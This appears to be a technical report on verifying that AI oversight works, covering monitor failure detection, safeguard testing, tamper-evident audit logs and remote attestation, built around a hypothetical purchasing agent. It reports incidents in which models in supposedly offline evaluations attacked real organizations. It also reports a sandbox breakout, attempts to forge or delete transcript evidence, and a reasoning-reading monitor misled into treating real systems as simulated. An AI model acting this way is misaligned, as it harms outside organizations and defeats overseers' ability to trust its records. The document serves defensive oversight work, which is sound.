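A stopped log feed is probably the hardest of these failures to notice because the reviewing model still works. Like the alarm computer at Salem, it keeps running. Its heartbeats arrive on time, and its queue is empty, as it would be if the model had caught up with its work.

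A program can work out the status of the chain from the status of each link. If any link is off, the chain is off. If no link is off but at least one is unknown, the chain is unknown. If no link is off or unknown but at least one is degraded, the chain is degraded. The chain is in force only if every link is. If a link has a backup, such as a colleague the system calls when the manager does not answer, that link is off only when neither person can be reached.

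A chain fails more often than any one of its links. If each of the four links works 99% of the time, and they fail independently, the whole chain works about 96% of the time (0.99⁴ ≈ 0.961). The monitor is then not fully working for almost an hour a day, even though every team responsible for a link could report 99% reliability.

A warning that the chain is broken must not depend on that chain. If the alert channel is down, a warning sent through it will not arrive. Salem's operators found their fault because the printer did not depend on the panels. The purchasing company could use a second messaging service, or have the agent's payment tool stop when it no longer receives a signal that the monitor is working.

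### How long a failure can go unnoticed

A common way to detect a failure is to check at regular intervals and raise an alarm after several misses in a row. If the checks are *T* minutes apart and the alarm is set to go off after *n* misses, it comes between (*n* − 1)*T* and *nT* minutes after the failure. With a check every 15 minutes and an alarm after two misses, the delay is 15 to 30 minutes. At 40 actions an hour, the purchasing agent would take 10 to 20 actions before anyone knew.

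Suppose the invented company used this scheme, and the monitor failed just after passing a check at 02:00. In this worst case, it would miss the checks at 02:15 and 02:30, and the alarm would come at 02:30, after 20 actions. The hourly test in the status record also happened to find the failure at 02:30.

Waiting for a second missed check before raising an alarm delays detection but prevents many false alarms. Suppose a healthy monitor randomly misses 1% of its checks, for example because of a slow network. The table compares three schemes.

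| Check every | Alarm after | Longest delay | Most actions before the alarm | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1 miss | 15 minutes | 10 | About one a day |
| 15 minutes | 2 misses | 30 minutes | 20 | About one every 100 days |
| 5 minutes | 2 misses | 10 minutes | 6 or 7 | About one every 35 days |

Checking every five minutes and waiting for two misses is faster than the first scheme and raises far fewer false alarms. The figures assume that misses are independent, but a ten-minute network fault would cause several at once, so false alarms would probably be more common in practice.

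The company could also compare counts of actions. The payment and email systems record how many actions the agent has taken, and the monitor records how many it has reviewed. If the monitor is normally less than a minute behind, an alarm could sound when it falls four actions behind, which would take about six minutes at the agent's usual rate. The company should not take the count of actions from the log feed that the monitor reads, because if the feed stopped, both counts would stop and still match. Even with separate sources, the comparison cannot detect a monitor that reviews every action and approves them all.

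Detection alone would not have protected the company much. Only 20 of the 120 unmonitored actions happened before the 02:30 alarm. The other 100, including 5 of the 6 payments, happened while the company knew, or could have known, that the monitor was off. If the alarm had automatically put payments on hold, those 5 would have waited until the monitor was back.

### Sandboxes that were open by mistake

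In 2026 several of Anthropic's models had internet access in test environments that everyone involved believed were offline. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation and had no internet access. It had live access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

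The tests also left out the usual safeguards against misuse, to measure what the models could do without them, so a great deal depended on the sandbox. In a status record, the sandbox's declared status would be "in force" and its true status would be "off".

The models' actions affected real organizations. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as the fictional target, obtaining credentials, downloading user data and deleting records. Claude Mythos 5 affected 15 outside systems and got further into the infrastructure of a security company it had not set out to target. An internal research model attacked a third organization and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic was able to reach two of the affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything before being contacted.

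Anthropic found the open internet connection by searching its records, not by checking the sandbox. It began the search only after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. The search missed some other runs with internet access, including a fourth incident from January, which Anthropic identified only in August and reported in September. After identifying it, the company widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

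Anthropic's explanation changed as it learned more. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told something false and seemed to believe it. Six weeks later it concluded that the models' behavior had been misaligned, because they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

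Some of the evidence came from rerunning the models from points in the original transcripts after changing what they saw. Claude Mythos 5 did not meaningfully change its behavior when it saw clearer evidence that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack significantly less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorized the attack. An accurate status would therefore have prevented some of the harm, but perhaps not all. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

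Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify that configuration before every evaluation. It has also built a program that monitors Anthropic's own tests for unexpected internet access, blocks it, ends the task and alerts a person. The two measures catch different failures. Checking the configuration before a run should find a connection that someone left open, but it probably would not have helped OpenAI, whose sandbox was closed until the models broke out of it.

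Anthropic also recommends wording limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. The model relies on the prompt for information about its safeguards. If the sandbox turns out to be open, the instruction still applies, but a false claim that there is no internet access may lead the model to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

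Not every incident of this kind involved a false status. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test in which it had deliberately been given internet access. But a shared supplier can spread a false status widely. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* links one vendor to breaches at three AI labs and describes this as a problem in the evaluation supply chain. A developer that relies on a supplier's sandbox needs its own way to check the sandbox.

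### Testing a safeguard in service

A heartbeat shows that a program is running, but to find out whether a safeguard works, a company has to test it with something it should catch. The nuclear industry routinely tests standby equipment for this reason. A case at Indian Point Unit 3 in New York shows both the value of such tests and the risk of doing them rarely. In July 1992 a supplier's technician reinstalled software in a backup safety system and misplaced a required 40-second delay while adjusting it. Nobody tested the system adequately afterward. According to the NRC, the plant found the fault on December 31, during its twice-yearly test. For almost six months, the system would have failed to start certain pumps under some conditions.

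The fake payment that the invented company sends its monitor every hour is a suitable test as long as it cannot move money. The company inserts the payment into the same log feed as the agent's real actions, and the payment system refuses to carry out any payment on its list of tests. The monitor must not be able to see that list or otherwise recognize the tests, or it may pass them without being able to catch a real problem. The test succeeds only if the warning reaches the end of the chain, the manager's phone, within a set time. Afterward, the company labels the payment as a test in its records so that nobody mistakes it for a real one.

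The last step, the manager's response, is awkward to test because hourly tests would wake her. The company could check every hour that warnings reach her phone, and ask her to acknowledge one test at the start of each shift. If she doesn't answer a real warning within five minutes, the system can pause payments automatically.

A company can test a sandbox before each run by having a program inside it try to contact an outside address that the company controls. If the message arrives, the sandbox is open and the run should not start. This test might well have exposed the connection in Anthropic's evaluations before any model used it. Anthropic also asks partners to have the model itself look for weaknesses in the sandbox, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, with instructions to stop and report if it gets out. To test an approval gate, the company can send a harmless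 request that should wait for approval, and if the request goes through without it, the gate is off.

Tests have to resemble the problems that the safeguard exists to catch. At the FitzPatrick plant in New York, engineers found in 1991 that part of a temperature monitoring system had the wrong settings. According to the NRC, that part should have discarded readings that differed from the average by more than 100%, but it was set to discard any that differed by more than 10%. If one area had overheated, the system could have discarded the readings that showed it. A test with ordinary temperatures would not have revealed this. Similarly, a monitor's log feed might drop actions that are unusually long or oddly formatted, and the company would discover this only if its tests included such actions.

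Some tests should also include a false excuse for the action the monitor is meant to catch. Anthropic checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents in its evaluations. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. But a set of monitors that read a model's reasoning afterward would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. The purchasing company could send a fake payment with a note that the account is only for testing, and see whether its monitor still flags the payment.

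It takes many successful tests to show that a monitor is reliable. If a monitor passes *n* independent tests and fails none, its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After passing all 24 hourly tests in a day, the monitor could still be missing roughly one in eight payments of the kind tested. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 300 tests without a failure, or twelve and a half days. The company can quickly detect that a monitor has stopped completely, because a single test is enough, but it needs much longer to estimate how often a working monitor fails.

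A change that ends a status entry early also calls for a new test. At Indian Point, a proper test on the day of the software installation would have found the fault.

### Approval in name only

An approval gate can pass every technical test even when no one has reviewed the action. Automatic approval is the easiest form of this to detect, because software can read the setting. It is also common. In Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, automatic approval was on in roughly one session in five for new users and more than two in five for experienced ones. These figures cover a single coding tool, so the rates for purchasing agents could be quite different.

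The status record should show the approval gate as off in those sessions. It should not list them as unmonitored for that reason alone, because a user who watches the agent and interrupts it is acting as a monitor, and monitoring has its own entry in the record. Since a user can change the setting mid-session, the gate should log whether a person approved each action or the setting let it through automatically.

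It is harder to tell whether a person who clicks "approve" has considered the request. Suppose the invented company adds a gate for payments, and the manager receives 48 requests a day. She approves all of them, usually within three seconds. Her speed suggests that she may not be considering them, but the payments may be routine enough to recognize at a glance. The lack of refusals is also weak evidence, because all 48 payments may have been correct.

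The company can test whether the gate works by planting errors. It occasionally sends the manager a payment request with the wrong account number, and the payment system blocks the transfer whatever she decides. Airports test their X-ray screeners in a similar way, by adding fake images of weapons to luggage scans. If the manager catches most of the errors, the gate is useful. If she approves them all, the company should record the gate as off for that kind of error, even though a person approved every request. The company should tell her that it runs such tests, but not when. The test may also show that the request itself is at fault, for example because it omits the supplier's usual account number, which she needs for comparison.

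People can also dismiss a warning that is correct. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes rejected correct automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

A stop button can also be ineffective. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. The purchasing company could test the button with a drill, asking the manager without notice to stop the agent and measuring the time until its last action. If she needs four minutes to find the right screen and the agent spends another six finishing its queued tasks, it will have taken six or seven more actions.

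## Keeping a record that an auditor can check

Months after the invented company's monitor failed, an auditor wants to know whether anything reviewed the payment that reached the bank at 02:10. The company has since repaired the monitor, and its status page shows only the current status. The auditor has to rely on what the company, the bank and others recorded that night.

### What the log has to hold

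Most guidance on logging concerns what the agent did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to capture inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, and advises deployers to protect the log against tampering. Such a log would give the auditor the payment's amount, account and time, but wouldn't show whether the monitor had reviewed it. To show that, the log also needs to record status changes, completed reviews, approvals and gaps in oversight.

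The record should include two times for each status change: when the safeguard changed and when the company found out. For the monitor, these are 02:00 and 02:30. The auditor needs the earlier time to avoid counting the first 20 unmonitored actions as monitored, and the later time to tell which actions went out with a false status. When the company works out the earlier time, it should add a new entry and keep the old one unchanged, because the old entry shows what the company believed when it dealt with the supplier and the bank.

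The monitor should log every review it completes, not only its alarms, so that the auditor can clear the 20 actions between the 01:30 test and the failure.

An approval entry has to identify the exact action. "Payment approved, 14:05" could refer to any payment that afternoon, so the entry should include the supplier, account number and amount. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes a signed record tied to the exact request the system sends after authorization. An auditor could then check whether the account number changed between the manager's approval and the payment.

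Removed entries are easier to find if every entry is numbered, because their numbers will be missing. In *HANSARD*, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) propose a design for investigating harm by groups of agents, in which independent recorders number the entries on each channel, such as tool calls or messages. Numbering works only on channels that a recorder watches, so before the agent starts, its deployer also signs a list of the channels it records and the known channels it does not. An auditor can then distinguish evidence that the deployer never planned to keep from evidence that has disappeared.

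### A claim that records can settle

Good records cannot settle a vague statement. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, published in October, calls a claim auditable only if it fixes four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy, including its version
- the actions and the period it covers
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
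- the rule for deciding

Zhao adapted the definition from established audit practice, in which an auditor accepts a job only after asking whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable. The claim "Our agent is safe" fails this test before the auditor opens any logs. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but does not specify which records would show whether a given claim is true.

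An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that any action broke the policy. It is supported if the evidence shows that the records captured every action and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. If the alleged violation is an absence, such as a missing approval, the record that should contain the approval must be complete for the period, because otherwise the approval may have been given and its entry lost.

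In Zhao's worked case, a firm's agent summarizes documents and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao constructed the records for teaching and ran no agent, so the case illustrates the method but does not show how often such problems occur.

The auditor first rewrites the statement as a claim about every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March. Under version 3 of the firm's policy, each one needs a grant, a permission that the firm's authorization server issues. The grant must name the recipient and identify the attachment, and a signed-in person must have approved it before the email went out. The rewritten claim is narrower than the original statement because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once. The auditor can determine whether it is true from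 the agent's own log, the authorization server's log of grants, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step and lets the agent email any address, although the task involves only one outside lawyer. The auditor cannot tell whether the claim about March is true, because a configuration does not record emails.

In State B, all three records for one email are consistent. The server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, and four seconds later the gateway logged delivery to the approved recipient with the approved attachment. This email was compliant, but the auditor still has to check every other delivery in March the same way.

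The click in the chat window falls under state C. Someone using an employee's account confirmed an attachment in the agent's chat interface, and the agent then sent it to a press address. The gateway logged the delivery, but the server's log has no grant for it. If that log is complete, this one email contradicts the claim for the whole month.

The agent's interface wrote the confirmation, which shows only that the interface logged a click under the employee's account. The employee may well have wanted the email sent, but the draft internet standard that the firm follows states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". Similarly, if the purchasing agent's own software logs "manager clicked OK", the auditor needs a separate record of what the manager approved.

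In State D, the agent's log lists no grant for another email, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. The verdict on this email is undecidable. Zhao considers it an error to report a violation, because a grant may have existed even though the surviving records don't include one. The auditor reports the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping, because an operator that always got the benefit of the doubt would have a reason to lose logs. Zhao leaves open whom the uncertainty should count against when a record lacks the needed information.

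In State E, the agent's log is signed and passes every check for tampering. It lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The fourth email is undecidable until another record shows who sent it.

### Why three conditions are necessary

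Zhao proves that no sound rule can support such a claim unless the evidence meets three conditions. The proofs use a simple model in which the agent and the team that runs it write their own log and may leave actions out, but never invent any. The model also assumes that independent writers, such as the mail gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them.

Suppose two histories would leave the auditor with identical records, but the claim is true in one and false in the other. A rule that uses only the records must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in one history and "contradicted" in the other, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable". Each condition follows from constructing such a pair of histories.

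An auditor needs a record that the agent does not write. If the agent's log for a month lists 50 emails, all with valid approvals, the agent could still have sent a 51st that nobody approved and that it did not log. An auditor who reads only the log cannot rule this out, and so cannot confirm that every email was approved. A gateway that every email must pass through would record the 51st. The auditor should compare the gateway's record with the agent's log in both directions. A delivery with no log entry shows that the log is incomplete, and a log entry with no delivery may describe an email that was never sent.

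**Authorization tied to the action's details.** Suppose an independent server recorded that a manager approved a payment of $900, but not the account number. The record would be the same whether she approved the account that received the money or a different one. The record must therefore include every detail that the policy requires her to approve. She does not have to approve each payment separately. Zhao warns that approving every action one at a time may encourage people to trust the machine without thinking, while a grant for a defined batch is still checkable. Neither individual nor batch approval records show what she understood.

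An auditable log needs both integrity and completeness. It has integrity if nobody has altered its entries, and it is complete if it contains every event. Companies often protect integrity with hash chains and signatures, but people can easily mistake these for proof that the log is complete.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from data. Changing one character produces a different fingerprint, and there is no known practical way to find other data that matches a good one. In a hash chain, each entry *eᵢ* stores the fingerprint of the entry before it:

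prevᵢ = *H*(*eᵢ*₋₁)

If someone edits entry 50, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 51. They can update entry 51, but that changes its fingerprint too, so they also have to update entry 52 and every entry after it. An operator with the whole log could do this quickly. The chain therefore needs a checkpoint, a recent fingerprint that someone outside the company holds and the operator cannot change.

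The company's software signs the entries with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the check succeeds, the holder of the secret key signed exactly those entries.

Suppose the purchasing agent's software never logs the 02:10 payment. The next entry stores the fingerprint of the last entry the software wrote, so every link and signature is valid. An outside checkpoint also matches, because it came from the same incomplete log. Numbering the entries reveals the gap only if the payment was assigned a number before its entry went missing.

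A claim is easier to contradict than to support, because one unapproved email is enough to contradict it. Even when the evidence meets all three conditions, supporting the claim may require more, such as assurance that no email can bypass the gateway. Zhao did not test the method on real records. The model's assumption that operators never invent actions is also generous, and an auditor who doubts it should look for independent evidence that each action happened.

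### How well a second record works

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested these ideas on coding agents. They examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework's own software. They then added a hash chain to one agent's log and made the harness, which writes the log, falsify it. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The hash chain still verified in all 28 runs, but a separate ledger of the traffic between the harness and the model exposed the false log each time.

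Logs can also be incomplete without sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used research tool, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither it nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, SWE-agent dropped replies from its record for this or one other reason. The records looked orderly, and the researchers found the omissions only by comparing them with the ledger.

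Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for comparing it with a second record. Dai and colleagues made one small change to each of 115 records and asked three AI models and a panel of people whether anyone had altered them. The best model detected 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones. By majority vote, the people detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. In a later test on new records, with the rules fixed in advance, comparison with the ledger exposed 64 of 66 alterations. The check for invented or changed entries flagged none of 84 unaltered records.

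If a harness showed the model a false test result and wrote the same result in its log, the ledger of messages would contain the falsehood too, so the ledger alone could not reveal it. Dai and colleagues caught this by also recording whether each test program had reported success or failure to the operating system. They tested only five harnesses, on tasks of at most seven minutes, so an agent that runs for weeks may have other problems. The ledger had to hold 1.08 times as much data as the records it was used to check, and the researchers' version took 2.78 times as much because two harnesses kept rewriting their files.

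The second record should be kept where the agent cannot reach it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) cites an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research into the OpenAI breakout. The groups documented attempts to forge, edit or delete evidence in the transcripts, and reported limited demonstrations in which forging a tool call succeeded.

### Signed conversation records

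If every company uses its own log format, an auditor has to learn a new one for each agent. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The latest version, dated August 31, is still a work in progress.

A record in this format contains an agent's messages, tool calls and results, and its reasoning if available. It can also contain system events, such as a change of permissions, and the locations of any sandboxes. A company could log a monitor failure as a system event. However, the draft does not fix a list of event types, so two companies might log the same event differently, one as "monitor-off" and the other as "review-paused". The draft also has no required field for a safeguard's condition.

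The company signs the record when the conversation ends or at set checkpoints. A purchasing agent that never stops would need checkpoints, perhaps every few minutes, because a signature cannot reveal changes made before signing. Birkholz and colleagues state that a valid signature shows who produced a record but does not guarantee that its contents are true. The times in the record are also the signer's claims. A separate field names the tool that made the recording, which helps an auditor judge whether the agent could have left things out.

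The prompts and tool results in these records may contain passwords, personal data or business secrets. Even if the company encrypts the contents, an outer label can reveal the agent's vendor and the times of the session. The draft recommends keeping records for at least 12 months, which conflicts with the privacy principle of deleting personal data early. One compromise is to delete the sensitive text and keep its fingerprint. An auditor could then use the fingerprint to check a copy found elsewhere, but not to recover the text.

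### Anchoring the log with an outside party

Anchoring means giving an outside party a fingerprint of the log, so that the operator cannot later rewrite it undetected. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) describe a system they built to do this on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. Each log entry includes fields for the proposed action, the policy checks, any human approval, what the agent actually ran and what changed.

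The system links the entries in a hash chain and groups them, for example in batches of 100. It pairs up the fingerprints in a batch, calculates a new fingerprint for each pair, and repeats this until one remains, called the Merkle root. It then combines this root, *Mₜ*, with the value for the previous batch:

*Rₜ* = *H*(*Mₜ* ∥ *Rₜ*₋₁)

The ∥ sign means joining the two pieces of data. The system publishes the 32-byte root *Rₜ* with a link to the previous value. To check one payment, an auditor uses its entry and about seven other fingerprints from the batch to recalculate the root, then compares the result with the published value. The auditor does not need to see the other 99 entries.

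In tests with simulated data, a hash chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine of ten positions in the log. It missed changes to the final entry, which has no later entry to check it against. Adding the Merkle roots made those changes detectable. Only the published values revealed a forked log, where an operator keeps two versions and shows them to different people.

An anchored fingerprint proves that the log existed in that form by a certain time. As Brömme points out, it does not prove that the entries are true or that the system captured everything. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, because an action that bypasses the recorder is not logged. Trusted hardware could make the recorder harder to bypass, but they have not built that protection.

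The full system used 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for a plain log. Publishing the values for 100,000 events cost an estimated $2.30 on a low-fee network built on Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The hypothetical purchasing agent takes about 350,000 actions a year, so its log would take up about 180 megabytes, and publishing its values on the low-fee network would cost roughly $8 a year. Storing full copies of emails and attachments would need more space.

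Batch size is a bigger concern for such a slow agent. At 40 actions an hour, a batch of 100 takes two and a half hours to fill, and until then someone who controls the system could rewrite the unpublished entries. Batches of 10 would shorten this to 15 minutes and cost about $80 a year. Brömme suggests anchoring important events immediately and routine ones in batches. The company could immediately anchor payments, approvals and changes in a safeguard's status.

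No log text goes on the blockchain. The company can encrypt each event with a separate key and give the auditor only the keys for the events under investigation. But if a court forces the company to hand over the key for a whole batch, the recipient can read everything in that batch. The company must also keep the encrypted events safe, because nobody can reconstruct a lost log from a 32-byte fingerprint.

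A blockchain is useful mainly when the parties have not agreed on anyone to trust. If the company, its supplier and its bank all accept the same timestamping service or auditor, sending the fingerprints there may be simpler and cheaper.

### Was the purchasing agent monitored all night?

Suppose the invented company tells its auditor that "the purchasing agent was monitored all night". The company and the auditor agree on what this claim means before they look at any records.

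| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Monitoring policy, version 4: the monitor completes a review of each action within five minutes |
| Actions and period | All 320 actions from 22:00 to 06:00 |
| Records and writers | Agent log (the agent's software); payment record (the bank); delivery log (the IT team's mail gateway); review log (the monitor, with storage under the security team's control) |
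| Contradicted if | Records establish that the agent took an action, and a complete review log has no timely review of it |
| Supported if | Independent records cover every action, and each has a timely review |
| Otherwise | Undecidable |

The agent's log has 320 entries, and its hash chain and signatures are valid. It marks the 02:10 payment "monitored", but the agent's software copied that word from an outdated status record. Neither this mark nor the click in the chat window is independent evidence that a review took place.

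A later payment contradicts the claim. The bank's record and the agent's log both show that the agent made a payment at 03:15. The review log has no review of it, and the monitor failed its tests at 02:30 and 03:30. The security team's storage system was accepting entries from other programs throughout, and the monitor's numbering shows no missing reviews. The auditor can reach this verdict without examining the other 119 unmonitored actions.

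The 02:10 payment needs more care because it falls between a test that the monitor passed and one that it failed. The last review before the gap, number 5,112, was at 01:59, and the next, number 5,113, was at 05:00. If the monitor had reviewed the payment but the log had lost the entry, a number should be missing. But a monitor that restarts from the last stored number could reuse the missing one, so the auditor should check how it numbers reviews after a restart. If it never reuses a number, the auditor can conclude that nothing reviewed the 02:10 payment in time.

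The company might then narrow its claim to say that the monitor reviewed every action that night outside the three-hour gap, which leaves 200 actions. The auditor can match the payments with the bank's record and the emails with the gateway's log. If the agent has no other way to pay or send email, and every payment and email has a timely review, the records support a claim about those two kinds of action.

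The claim about all 200 actions is undecidable, because only the agent's own software recorded its internal steps. If the mix of actions was the same as during the gap, about 140 of the 200 were internal steps. To make such a claim checkable in future, the company could route the agent's tools through a gateway that another team runs and that logs each use. It would also have to keep the logs until the audit. If the mail gateway deletes its log after 90 days and the auditor arrives after six months, the claim about emails is undecidable too.

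## Proving the status to people who do not trust the operator

The invented company's records may satisfy an auditor months later, but its bank has to decide about the payment at 02:10. The mark "monitored" comes from the company, and the bank may doubt the company's honesty, or just its competence. Remote attestation lets someone check what software a distant computer is running without taking its owner's word. It could give the bank good evidence about some of the company's safeguards but very little about others.

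### How remote attestation works

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an informational document from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the usual terms for remote attestation. The attester is the computer whose state is in question. The verifier judges the evidence about it and gives a verdict to the relying party. In one of the document's examples, the relying party is a bank whose system refuses to deal with another system unless it knows that system is in a good state. The document leaves message formats to other standards.

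If the invented company wanted to prove to its bank that it was running a particular monitor, the process would have four steps:

1. When the company's server loads the monitor, a protected part of the server measures the code by calculating its fingerprint.
2. The protected part signs the fingerprint with a key that neither the monitor nor the company can read.
3. The verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a reference value, the known fingerprint of the approved version. If anyone has changed a line of the code, the two will differ.
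4. The bank receives the verdict and applies its own rule, such as holding any payment over $1,000 that lacks a good one.

The part that measures has to be separate from the code it measures, or a tampered monitor could report the fingerprint of the genuine one. A trusted execution environment (TEE) provides this separation. It is protected hardware that runs code in isolation and can sign a statement of which code it ran. Many phones use one to protect fingerprint scans and cryptographic keys, and cloud companies rent them out as "confidential computing".

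The verifier needs the hardware's manufacturer to vouch for the signing key and somebody to supply the reference value. If the company supplies its own value, a match proves only that it ran the program it said it would run, and that program might approve every payment. The bank therefore needs someone it trusts to read the code and confirm that the approved version is a real monitor.

The verdict can reach the bank in two ways. In the "passport" model, the company gets a verdict from the verifier and shows it to any partner that asks. In the "background-check" model, the company sends its evidence to the bank, which forwards it to the verifier. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) lists drawbacks of the background check: the verifier may have to judge the same evidence many times, and the relying party (here, the bank) may see private details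 and has to wait for an answer. A passport avoids these problems, but the verdict gets older between uses.

### Why an old proof can mislead

Suppose a verifier approved the monitor at 01:30, and the company attaches that approval to the 02:10 payment. The signature is genuine and the fingerprint matches, but nothing is reviewing the payment.

Birkholz and colleagues describe three ways to establish how old evidence is. The attester can include a signed time, but this requires a clock that its owner cannot change, and many TEEs have no clock of their own. The bank can instead send a nonce, an unpredictable number that the attester must include in what it signs, which shows that the signature is newer than the bank's request. Or a trusted service can send everyone a new marker at regular intervals, say every five minutes. The bank can then tell which five-minute period the evidence belongs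 to without contacting the attester first. None of these methods proves that the evidence still describes the system, because the system can change immediately after producing it.

A nonce shows that the signature is new, but the signed facts may be older. A server usually takes a program's fingerprint when it loads the program. If the company loaded the right monitor on Monday and the log feed stopped on Thursday night, the monitor would still answer the bank's nonce correctly, with the right fingerprint, even though it was receiving no logs to review.

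The company can fix this by tying the proof to the payment. After each review, the monitor would have the TEE sign a fingerprint of the payment, its own verdict and the bank's nonce:

*d* = *H*(payment ∥ verdict ∥ nonce)

The approved code would request this signature only after completing a review. At 02:10 the company could not have produced the signature, whether the log feed or the reviewing model had failed. The bank would have to treat a missing proof as "unknown", because otherwise the company could hide a missed review by leaving the proof out. Similarly, in the approach of Birkholz and colleagues, a relying party does not believe by default that an attester complies.

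### Grades instead of pass or fail

A verifier often knows more than "pass" or "fail" can convey. Voit and colleagues propose four grades:

- Affirming: the verifier supports the claim.
- Warning: it has found something of concern, such as a known vulnerability.
- Contraindicated: it considers the attester untrustworthy in this respect.
- None: it makes no claim, perhaps because the evidence was insufficient or because the verifier itself malfunctioned.

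These grades resemble the four conditions in the status record but do not match them exactly. For example, a monitor that an engineer has stopped for an update is off but still trustworthy.

The verifier grades up to eight aspects of a system separately: its identity, configuration, running programs, files, hardware, protection of memory, protection of stored secrets, and sources of data. If several grades could apply to one aspect, the verifier must give the worst. None of the eight covers whether an alarm reaches a person. The verifier also gives a warning when data comes from systems that have not passed attestation, which would be a problem for agents such as a purchasing agent that routinely reads suppliers' emails. A bank that refused every agent with a warning would probably refuse all agents that read ordinary email.

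*EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026) defines a message that carries the grades, the time of issue, an optional expiry time and the verifier's identity. The message can also include an overall grade, which cannot be better than the worst grade of any part, but missing grades do not necessarily lower it. In one example, a protected workload gets "affirming" overall although the verifier has graded only its identity and made no claim about the programs it runs. The draft leaves the relying party to complete such an appraisal. The rule for the monitor's chain is safer for a bank that reads only the summary, because one unchecked link makes the whole chain "unknown". Both proposals are working-group drafts from May 2026 and may change.

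### Proof-of-Guardrail

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies remote attestation to an agent's guardrail, a program that checks the agent's inputs and outputs. In the paper's scenario, a developer advertises a guardrail but skips it or runs a weakened version. Users cannot inspect the agent, and the developer does not want to publish its prompts.

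One solution is to put a public guardrail around a private agent. The guardrail sits inside a wrapper program that handles all the agent's inputs and outputs, including its tool calls. A trusted execution environment (TEE) fingerprints the wrapper before loading the agent, so the proof covers the guardrail without revealing the agent. For each response, the TEE signs the wrapper's fingerprint together with a fingerprint of the input and the response. A user can then calculate the wrapper's fingerprint from its public code and check that both signed fingerprints match.

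Jin and colleagues built this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and talk to people on messaging platforms. They ran it in Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's cloud TEEs. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The two guardrails were Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, a tool that checks factual claims by searching the web.

The tampering tests changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed proof in 100, and the response shown to the user in another 100. The check failed in all 210 trials, as it should when something has been altered. These trials show that the software applies the cryptography correctly, but they do not cover attacks on the hardware or inputs designed to make the guardrail decide wrongly.

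Running inside the enclave made each step 25% to 38% slower:

| Step | In the enclave | On an ordinary server | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.55 seconds | 0.42 seconds | 30% |
| Response to the same prompts | 2.83 seconds | 2.05 seconds | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 20.4 seconds | 16.0 seconds | 28% |
| Response to the same questions | 2.41 seconds | 1.93 seconds | 25% |

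The times varied a lot between responses, so the percentages are rough. Producing a proof took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. The hypothetical purchasing agent acts once every 90 seconds on average, so delays of this size would hardly affect it.

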